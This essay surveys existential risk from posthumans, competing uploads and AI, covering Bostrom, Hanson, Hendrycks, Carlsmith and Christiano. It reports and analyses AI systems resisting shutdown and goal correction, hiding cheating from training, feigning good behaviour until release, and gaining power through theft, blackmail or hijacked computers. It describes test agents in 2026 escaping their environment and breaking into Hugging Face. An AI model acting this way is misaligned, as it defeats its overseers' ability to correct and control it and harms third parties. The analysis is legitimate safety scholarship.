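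Hughes hopes that humans, apes and posthumans will live as equals because they are all persons. Agar asks how everyone would come to see this, since apes have no political rights today and even animal-rights activists would save the human first in a lifeboat. Hughes himself worries in his 2007 letter that some posthumans might choose to remove all fellow-feeling for humans from their own minds, and he thinks a posthuman society would have to limit such choices.

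In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar considers a possibility worse than posthumans wrongly dominating humans, which is that they would be doing nothing wrong. He uses the term "post-persons" for beings with a higher moral status than persons. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, and a person's status is high enough that others may not normally sacrifice that person for their own benefit. Most people think mice have some moral status too, but accept that scientists may kill them to find treatments for humans. If post-persons stood to persons as persons stand to mice, it might be permissible for them to use humans in the same way. Humans could then justly object to the decision to create post-persons, but not to being used in their experiments.

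In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there is a moral status higher than that of persons. He treats personhood as a threshold. Any being that can reason about what to do and answer to others for it has full moral status, and greater ability does not raise that status. A genius does not have more rights than a person of average intelligence, so it is hard to see why ability beyond the human range would bring more rights. Nobody has described a capacity that would create a new threshold.

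Agar replies with an inductive argument. Humans treat stones, mice and people as having different levels of status, and greater mental capacities seem to mark the jumps between levels. This is some reason to expect a further level above people. Humans may be unable to describe that level, just as a mouse could not describe what makes a person special. Brennan points out that higher status would not *entail* that post-persons treated humans badly, but Agar infers the risk from how humans treat sentient animals.

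The way humans have treated animals supports the prediction better than the moral claim. Clever beings have often used less clever ones and may do so again, but this does not show that they are entitled to. If it is wrong to experiment on mice or apes, as many philosophers argue, the lower levels of the ladder partly reflect human prejudice, and adding levels above humans extends that prejudice. An induction from so few levels would be weak in any case. Still, it would make no practical difference to a human subject whether the posthuman in charge really was a post-person or only believed it was.

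### Which of these harms would be existential

A war that killed both humans and posthumans would be an existential catastrophe on either reading, provided the future would otherwise have been good. If posthumans exterminated humans or dominated them permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe on the human-centred reading, but on the value-centred reading it would depend on how good the posthuman future was. A civilisation founded on genocide might well have little value, though Torres's example of the religious uploads shows that this does not necessarily follow.

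The two readings differ even more on the moral-status version. Anyone who believes in post-persons and adopts the value-centred reading may have to regard their arrival as an improvement, even after counting the loss of the humans sacrificed. The kind of inequality Kornienko expects is an existential catastrophe on either reading only if it becomes permanent.

If everyone chose radical enhancement, there would be no unenhanced people left to dominate, but the things that Agar values might disappear. Because he thinks posthuman lives are not objectively worse, he cannot call this a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint, only a loss by human standards. His position therefore fits the human-centred reading. Ord, by contrast, says that he loves humanity "because of our capacity to flourish", and not because we are *Homo sapiens*, in a line from *The Precipice* that appears in The American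 Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*. He expects people who reached their full potential to become something beyond today's humanity.

The treaty could itself be a catastrophe by the value-centred standard. If countries enforced it for ever and extended it to every other form of radical enhancement, no one could become posthuman, and humanity would suffer what Bostrom calls a crunch. But countries could repeal the treaty, and the draft covers only cloning and heritable changes.

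## Bostrom's scenarios of competition among enhanced and artificial minds

Ordinary competition might also eliminate everything people value, without one group attacking or enslaving another. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how this could happen once people can upload and copy themselves. Enhancement and AI lead to the same outcome in these scenarios, because uploads are both enhanced humans and artificial minds. In Bostrom's classification this is a "whimper" rather than a "bang", because civilisation continues to grow richer and more complex.

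Bostrom raises this possibility, without predicting it, to undermine what he calls the Panglossian view. On this view, evolution has led from simple organisms to people and modern prosperity, and so will probably continue in a good direction. One problem is that a planet where evolution failed early would have no observers. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before it produced intelligent observers, the observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long run of success. And even if past progress was inevitable, the traits it produced, such as consciousness and a love of music, may have been useful only for a time.

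### Outsourcing and drudgery

In Bostrom's first scenario, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate single mental abilities, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and are more profitable, so minds become standardised. An upload finds it cheaper to rent arithmetic from a specialist firm than to maintain its own. Later it rents language, and eventually the ability to make decisions about its own life. Some uploads, whom Bostrom compares to people who knit their own cardigans, prefer to do their own thinking, but they gradually lose out because they are less efficient.

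Bostrom accepts that the process might stop early. A mind's arithmetic module might have to fit its language module so closely that something like a whole human mind remained the most efficient arrangement. But human minds developed under the constraints of biological neurons, and the best design could be very different for software that can copy modules at will.

To explain why nobody conscious would be left, Bostrom compares the new arrangements with corporations and with parts of a brain. A corporation contains people, but most of us don't think it has feelings of its own. Similarly, a surgeon who removes a diseased module from a patient's brain doesn't wrong the module. Bostrom concludes that a society could contain structures far more intelligent than anything alive today and still have no member whose welfare mattered.

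This is the least secure step in the scenario. If Chalmers's functionalism is right, some networks of modules might well be conscious. But his argument from gradual uploading does not guarantee that they would be, because it applies only to exact substitutes for neurons. Competition would preserve the most productive arrangements, and it would be lucky if those were also conscious.

In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People joke, dance, play games, fall in love and study philosophy because they inherited dispositions that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the most successful beings might do nothing but intense, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output. They would multiply, and beings with wider interests would become rare or disappear.

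Bostrom calls the world at the end of the first scenario an "uninhabited society". On his value-centred reading, the loss is that the machines have no experiences or welfare, so the wealth benefits nobody. He doesn't mind that they have replaced biological humans, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. On the human-centred reading, the catastrophe may have come earlier, when uploads replaced people with bodies.

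The two readings also differ over a milder outcome. "Eudaemonic agents", Bostrom's term for beings that stay conscious and keep up their interests, might survive without falling in number while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. Someone who only wanted humans to be safe could perhaps accept that. But Bostrom calls it a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported far more good lives.

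### How copying drives down income

Average income has risen because the world economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom says population growth hasn't caught up because people don't try to have as many children as possible and because human reproduction is slow. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. An upload, by contrast, could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult with all the original's skills. Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less.

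Even much slower copying would overwhelm a fast-growing economy. Take some invented numbers: an economy starts with one upload, every upload copies itself once a month, and output grows tenfold a year. If $y_0$ is the starting income, income per head after $t$ years is

$$y(t) = y_0\left(\frac{10}{2^{12}}\right)^{t}$$

After one year, 4,096 uploads share ten times the original output, so each has about 1/410 of the starting income. After two years, about 16.8 million uploads share a hundred times the original output, and each has about 1/168,000 of the starting income.

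Incomes would not fall that far, because uploads need hardware and electricity, and copying would stop once nobody could afford to run another copy. With these numbers, an upload that began with a hundred times its running costs would reach that point in less than ten months. Bostrom expects a guaranteed minimum income scheme would quickly go bankrupt if uploads could reproduce without limit. Settling space would not solve the problem either, because even if colonists spread in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only polynomially, while an unrestrained population of uploads would grow exponentially.

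Uploads that copy themselves freely could become the majority even if most uploads refused to do so. If 999 uploads refuse and one copies itself every month, with its copies doing the same, it and its copies will outnumber the others after ten months. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would copy themselves freely as uploads, and would give up leisure or outsource their minds if that helped them compete. Once wages fell to subsistence level, an upload that spent two hours a day on philosophy might be unable to pay for its hardware. The 999 could still live well if they owned property, but only as long as the majority respected their ownership.

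### Play as a signal of fitness

One might object that evolution has not made animals or people purely frugal. Peacocks grow extravagant tails, and people throw parties and write poetry. A common explanation is that these displays are hard-to-fake signs of health, wealth or good connections. Humour and music might survive among uploads for the same reason.

Bostrom can't rule this out, but he doesn't think anyone should count on it. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce without sex. Uploads might also have cheaper ways to prove their qualities, such as hiring auditors to inspect their minds directly. Lenders already judge borrowers more by their bank statements than by their Rolex watches. And the displays that survived might have no value in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of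 wealth.

The point about auditors is the strongest, because extravagant display is useful as a signal mainly when a quality is hard to check. Some uploads would no doubt dance because they liked it, but it would be a hobby that gave them no economic advantage.

### The singleton and its price

Governments might try to stop pure competitors from appearing. Error-correcting codes could prevent random mutations in uploads, but learning, new combinations of modules or persuasive ideas could still turn someone into a pure competitor. Preventing that might require a static society that banned all experimentation. Some people also already have the preferences of a pure competitor, and there is no decent way to make them disappear.

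Bostrom therefore proposes changing which traits succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents, meaning conscious minds with wide interests. Uploads would then outsource only the tasks where outsourcing brought the greatest return, and eudaemonic agents would still have a niche.

Bostrom gives several reasons for not leaving this to the market. The competitors might become powerful enough to rob everybody else, by force or by influencing legislation. The eudaemonic agents' values might drift over the generations. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people might all want conscious life to flourish in the distant future, but each knows that their contribution would make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

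A country that adopted the policy alone would give up some output, and rivals that did not tax outsourcing would outgrow it, so the competition between individuals would resume between states. A country that foresaw this might drop the policy before losing anything. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a self-enforcing moral code. He also considers whether eudaemonic agents could survive a war by joining the winning side in return for permanent guarantees, but the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, formed with more bloodshed.

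A singleton's lack of rivals also makes it dangerous. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime, like the dictatorship in Greaves's example. If it governed badly, it would not lose wars, trade and emigrants to better-run competitors, as countries can today. He leaves open whether anybody should promote a singleton now. That caution seems right, since his scenarios are conjectures, while oppressive governments are known to exist. But if upload populations could double in days, there would be little time to create a singleton after the danger became obvious.

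### Hanson's view of a world of uploads

The economist Robin Hanson made much the same economic prediction ten years earlier, but judges the result more favourably. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expects fast, cheap copying of uploads to make Darwinian evolution of values a powerful force again. He expects wages to fall while total wealth rises, and most uploads to value life even when it is hard or short. He thinks uploads could find life worth living even with crude artificial eyes and fingers, and could earn money in trades such as writing novels or doing mathematics.

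In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson forecasts a world of uploads, which he calls "ems", short for emulations. An employer trains one em for a job and copies it a million times. Ems displace humans in most jobs, and the economy may double every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year, enough to keep up with the monthly copying in the earlier example. But ems could copy themselves faster than that, and Hanson also expects wages close to subsistence.

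Hanson tries to reassure readers about those wages in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016). He points out that almost every animal that ever lived, and almost every human until a few hundred years ago, lived at about that level, and that a billion people still do. He adds that poor ems, unlike poor humans, need not suffer hunger or pain. Caplan is not comforted, and asks why employers would not mostly copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If Caplan is right, Hanson's world looks much more like Bostrom's second scenario.

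The disagreement between Hanson and Bostrom is partly about value. Someone who judges outcomes by total well-being could prefer billions of short, busy lives to a few thousand leisured ones, provided each is worth living. Hanson does not insist on this preference. In a passage in *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, he writes that if readers still want to disown their likely descendants after studying them in detail, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

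A more important question, and a factual one, is whether a whole brain would remain the most efficient unit to copy. As long as it does, Hanson's ems remain recognisably human however hard they work, because they are copies of whole human brains. If firms could take minds apart and keep only the profitable modules, Hanson's world would be a stage on the way to Bostrom's first scenario.

### Natural selection among AI systems

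The selection argument does not require uploads. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) applies it to AI systems that companies and armed forces build from scratch. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

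He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, even without selfish intent. Lions that kill other males' cubs are selfish in this sense, because the lionesses then mate again sooner and the killers leave more offspring. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless often counts too.

Hendrycks bases the first premise on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes or sex, and AI systems meet all three, since developers build many different models, reuse code and data from old ones, and copy whatever sells. A human generation takes decades, but Hendrycks thinks several AI generations could eventually pass in minutes.

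Hendrycks argues that the selfishness would come from competition. He imagines that one company tells its AI agents not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so on average they do better, and other companies copy them. As months pass without an obvious mistake, managers remove human checks to save money. Eventually AI systems design their successors, and the original designers' intentions stop mattering. A few responsible developers can't prevent this, because less careful rivals outcompete them. But Hendrycks thinks unprecedented global coordination could stop the process, which is close to Bostrom's conclusion.

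The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), asked for an actual model instead of verbal arguments, since biology and economics have plenty of models. A toy model shows why he was right to ask. Suppose law-abiding and law-breaking agents start in equal numbers, and companies make 10 per cent more copies of the law-breakers in each round. After 50 rounds, the ratio of law-breakers to law-abiders is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117 to 1, so law-breakers make up more than 99 per cent of the total. If fines and angry customers lead companies to make 10 per cent fewer copies of law-breakers instead, their share falls to about half of 1 per cent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which will happen.

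### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their criticism on this gap. They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. A dog that bites people will often die or never get to breed. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks proves only that selection will occur in this broad sense, then draws conclusions that hold for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. They consider AI systems domesticated because humans decide which ones to develop, release or scrap.

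They accept that domesticated AI systems could be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill. They argue only that competition need not make systems selfish or hungry for power, and they support this with the history of other technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

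The aviation example shows that markets can reward safety, but airlines have an unusually strong incentive because a crash kills their own customers. An AI agent that quietly breaks the law may benefit its owner and harm only strangers. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from aviation in other ways, such as its wide range of uses and opaque inner workings, but they reply that breeders improved crops for centuries without understanding genes.

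Boudry and Friederich's criticism is weaker against Bostrom, because they define domestication by who controls reproduction, and his uploads control their own. Such uploads would be "feral" from the start, and Boudry and Friederich accept that feral AI systems in a truly Darwinian contest would be a grave danger. They doubt that highly intelligent beings would submit to blind evolution when they could direct it themselves. But Bostrom sees the difficulty as one of coordination, since every upload might see where competition was leading and still be unable to stop it alone.

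Researchers now disagree about how close AI systems are to evolving outside human control. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They think current research may be moving towards the latter. They also find the comparison with farm animals too comforting, because farmers select for traits such as milk and fur, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which is what gives humans control over animals.

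Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only play chess, and the worry is about systems that can act in the world. Another objection is that thousands of users now copy and modify openly available models. Boudry replies that these users are still breeders, just as medieval farmers were without a central plan.

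In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues point out that breeders of complex AI can test only how a system behaves, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They admit that this isn't yet evolution, but it weakens the claim that humans control all AI reproduction.

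Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and that attempts to eradicate them would favour the strains that were hardest to kill, as antibiotics do with bacteria. He expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, not the end of humanity, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He notes that humans are an exception, having driven several species of large animals to extinction. This is awkward for his argument because those animals faced a far more intelligent competitor. Boudry answers that feral AI would also have to compete with domesticated AI on the human side, so his argument depends heavily on whether the domesticated systems stay obedient and keep up with the feral ones.

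## Takeover by superintelligent AI

Boudry expects domesticated AI systems to help people fight feral ones, but the domesticated systems would not help if they had only seemed obedient. In the best-known argument for existential risk from AI, developers build systems far more capable than people, the systems turn out to have goals nobody intended, and they take control before anyone can stop them. This could happen within a single generation of systems, without any natural selection.

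The argument has three parts. AI might improve very quickly once it could do AI research. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it reasons to gain power. Developers do not know how to make sure that a system has the goals they intended.

### The speed of an intelligence explosion

In his 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, Good did not specify how long each generation of machines would take to design the next. If each took a decade, people would have plenty of time to study every new machine.

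The AI researcher Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made chatbots practical, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI. He gives a modern version of Good's argument in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). Once AI systems do all the research on AI, any improvement in training gives a company more and better automated researchers, which make the next improvement. Christiano thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He expects the result to be superintelligence.

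Two things could prevent this. Discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments need computer chips, which companies can't multiply as easily as software. A toy model shows what is at stake in the first of these. Suppose each step doubles the speed of the AI researchers, the first step takes 12 months, and every step needs $k$ times as much work as the one before. Step $n$ then takes

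$$T_n = 12 \times \left(\frac{k}{2}\right)^{n-1} \text{ months}$$

If $k$ is 1.5, the steps take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. The first ten steps take a little over 45 months and make the researchers about 1,000 times as fast, with most of the speed-up coming near the end. If $k$ is 3, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though machines do all the work. An explosion needs $k$ below 2, and nobody knows whether it is. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks the feedback may be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in November 2026 he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier, and said that the data deserved little confidence.

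A takeover could happen without an intelligence explosion, but a fast explosion would leave people less time to learn from small failures and would make a lead of a few months much more valuable to whoever had it, human or AI.

### Almost any goal, and similar means

The second part of the argument rests on two theses that *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out and defends. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to maximise the number of paperclips.

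Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This narrow definition lets him avoid much of the dispute between Hume and Kant, because even if a fully rational being would have to be moral, a machine might plan very well and lack whatever else full rationality requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning.

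The thesis is only about what is possible. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), points out that very capable systems might still tend to have decent goals in practice. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone would bring this about. Making a chess system more intelligent when it is programmed to lose will make it better at losing, and it will not come to see that it ought to win.

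Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for almost any end, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One is survival. An agent with a goal for next year is more likely to achieve it if it still exists then, even if it places no value on its own existence. Another is keeping its goals the same. If engineers change a paperclip-maker to want staples, the world will contain fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goals is more basic than survival, because software can lose one copy with little harm to its goal if another copy keeps pursuing it. These two aims give an agent reasons to resist both being switched off and being corrected. Carlsmith makes the same case for power in general, since money, computers and influence help with most objectives.

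There are exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. The second exception gives developers some hope, because they could try to build a system that wants people to be able to correct it.

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that people crave power because evolution made them that way, and that a machine has no such history. But Bostrom doesn't attribute human urges to machines. He opens his paper by mocking old science-fiction magazine covers, on which bug-eyed aliens carry off women in torn dresses, for assuming that aliens would share human tastes. He also avoids the word "drive", which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had used for these tendencies, because people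 can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

An AI system's reasons to seek power can be weak, though. A system that has ten seconds to translate a letter gains nothing from a bank account. The reasons get stronger as the task gets longer and harder, and weaker as the risk of getting caught rises. The theses are therefore most worrying for systems that pursue long projects on their own, which are also the systems companies most want to sell.

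### Giving a system the intended goals

None of this would matter much if developers could choose a system's goals. In 2012, Bostrom expected simple goals, such as making paperclips, to be easier to build in than human values, but developers today don't write goals into their systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts many tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose how attempts are scored, but several motives could lead to a high score. A system might try to do what its users want, to pass tests, or to get a high score by any available method. These motives produce much the same behaviour until a situation arises where they would lead to different actions. Carlsmith describes training as a search for systems that perform well on some measure, in which developers don't directly control or understand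 what those systems want.

Christiano thinks that training agents to get as much reward as they can could lead them to seek power, undermine human control and hide the evidence. Penalties for cheating do not reliably solve this. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano and Wiblin report that AI models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is unsurprising, since developers can only penalise cheating they notice, so training rewards a system for hiding its cheating as well as for being honest.

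Training can also change a model far more than developers expect. The researcher Owain Evans and his team gave a language model some narrow training and found that it soon praised dictators and offered malicious advice, which Evans calls "emergent misalignment", according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*. This is good evidence that developers can't predict how training will generalise, but much weaker evidence of power-seeking, because a model can give malicious answers without pursuing any plan.

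Deception would be worse, since a system with unwanted goals could behave well until its developers released it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which recasts Carlsmith's argument, lists a separate precondition for this danger: the system must know that it is an AI and be able to tell whether it is still in training. Without that knowledge, it couldn't delay its bad behaviour until after training. Carlsmith isn't sure how common such deception would be. The system would have to care about what happened after its training, gain enough from its release to make the pretence worthwhile, and fool developers who were looking for it.

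### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith combined the parts into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make plans to pursue objectives and understand what they could gain by having power over people. The running total and the last column of the table come from multiplying his numbers.

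| By 2070 | Probability | Running total | Final total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
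| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

The total is a product, so halving any one probability halves it. Raising the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 could increase it the most. Someone who thinks AI companies will probably find a cheap way to prevent power-seeking might put premise 3 at 10 per cent, which gives a total of 1.3 per cent. Putting premises 3 and 5 at 80 per cent each gives about 21 per cent.

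Carlsmith puts premise 3 at only 40 per cent partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many faults and thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expects public anger, regulation and the threat of lawsuits to deter companies from releasing systems that might be unsafe. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expects smaller accidents to come first, so the premise is true only if people fail to respond to them properly.

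Premise 6 is true by definition on the human-centred reading but not on the value-centred one, and Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought about it very much. He doesn't claim that humans have a permanent right to rule over AI. He thinks that sharing power with AI might turn out to be right, but that people should choose this knowingly rather than have machines they no longer control force it on them.

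A long chain of premises can make a risk look too low, because people hesitate to call anything 95 per cent likely and so each added premise tends to reduce the total. Ten premises at 80 per cent each, for example, give 11 per cent. Carlsmith tried to correct for this by compressing the argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again give about 5 per cent. He more or less concedes that this check isn't worth much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He would also add a percentage point or two because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

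Events since then bear mostly on the first two premises. AI companies now build and sell agents that make plans, and the best of these already do some kinds of mathematics and hacking at a very high level. If premises 1 and 2 were certain and Carlsmith's other numbers stayed the same, his overall estimate would be 9.9 per cent. The other numbers should probably change too, though. Carlsmith noted that 50 years was a long time in which to make progress on premise 3, and researchers have had only a small part of it.

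### From seeking power to getting it

Carlsmith discusses some ways a power-seeking AI system might gain power. It might steal money or earn it, rent or hijack computers to run more copies of itself, pay people to work for it or blackmail them, and influence politics. Copies might coordinate far better than human groups do. The system could also rely mostly on peaceful means, by selling things people want to buy.

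He thinks each of these has limits. An AI that is good at hacking would still have to beat defences that other AI systems had helped to build. Developing new technology takes laboratories and physical experiments, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large projects are hard to hide. An AI that outperforms every individual scientist may still lose to a society of people with AI working for them. However, a takeover doesn't require a single machine that rules the world. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees without any one person or institution being in charge, and many competing AI systems could likewise leave humans with no say.

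Some critics expect people to have plenty of time to react. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" that will spread over decades, as electricity did, while companies and governments learn to control it. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He expects AI accidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he notes that people have held back from powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents turned some countries against nuclear power, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

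An intelligence explosion could take place inside two or three companies that already use AI for their own research, so the slow spread of AI through the economy would not necessarily slow it. Safety measures may make a system less capable or more expensive, so careful developers could lose out to careless rivals, as Hendrycks fears. People can only learn from failures they see, and a system might behave well for years after its release because an open attempt to gain power was not yet worth the risk.

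### Evidence from 2026

In his November lectures in Toronto, Christiano cited a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that uses freelance jobs which take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2 per cent of these jobs acceptably a year earlier, and by his account they now complete about 40 per cent, as Infobae reports. But the systems still fail at most of the jobs, and someone trying to gain political power would not have the clear instructions that come with a freelance job, or a customer who can say whether the work is good.

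Evidence about AI systems' goals is scarcer. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

The agents behaved much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Their goal was to do well on a test, and gaining access to someone else's computers was a means to that. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports Christiano as saying that they attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might have useful information, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. On either account, no one had given them the goal of breaking into Hugging Face. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that they also divided the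 work among themselves, although OpenAI had meant them to operate in isolation.

The incident is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems have large ambitions. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, so their readiness to hack is less revealing than their choice of target. Their goal, a high score on a test, was also small and short-term. Christiano and Wiblin argue that the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano says that this and similar events have done only "very small-scale harms". He fears irreversible harm if much more powerful systems, trained on a wider range of tasks, behaved the same way.

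Other sceptics doubt that present methods will produce such systems. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Recent results in mathematics make their view harder to believe, at least for abstract reasoning. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano says AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with a proof that a computer can check.

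Mathematics suits these methods unusually well, though, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct and training can reward it accordingly. Christiano asks what would happen if machine learning followed the same course as mathematics. He concedes that it is messier and depends more on computing power, but notes that it attracts far more money. LeCun and Marcus may yet be right about tasks in which nobody can check the answer quickly, such as persuading voters or running a company for ten years. Much of what a takeover requires would be work of this kind.

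### Christiano's lectures and other estimates

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety, from 9 to 11 November 2026, and he and Wiblin published them with an introduction. Speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, Christiano opens by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He says that even an American president who tried to stop the AI systems during a takeover would be as helpless as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if nobody did, he would consider a takeover a terrible outcome because it would end human self-determination, a view close to the human-centred reading.

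He gives no overall probability in the opening lecture. He says the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower because he does not expect them to go that fast, but he calls the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government action. Newspapers can easily misreport this conditional estimate as a flat prediction of 50 per cent.

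In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, which implies an average risk of about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-November he thought a takeover within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more likely if companies raced ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down. If the coin flip is read as a 50 per cent chance of losing control once superintelligence exists, the combined risk is about 17 per cent, which is consistent with his view that racing would raise the risk significantly above 10 per cent.

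Constantin says the hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems helped change his mind. He now wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He worries that thieves could steal the methods, and that if a company later slowed down for safety, someone else would use its work to get ahead. He admits that few people share this view.

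In December 2024, Hinton estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Published estimates are hard to compare because they cover different events and periods.

| Source of the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
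| Carlsmith, April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | The same | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction caused by AI | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% |
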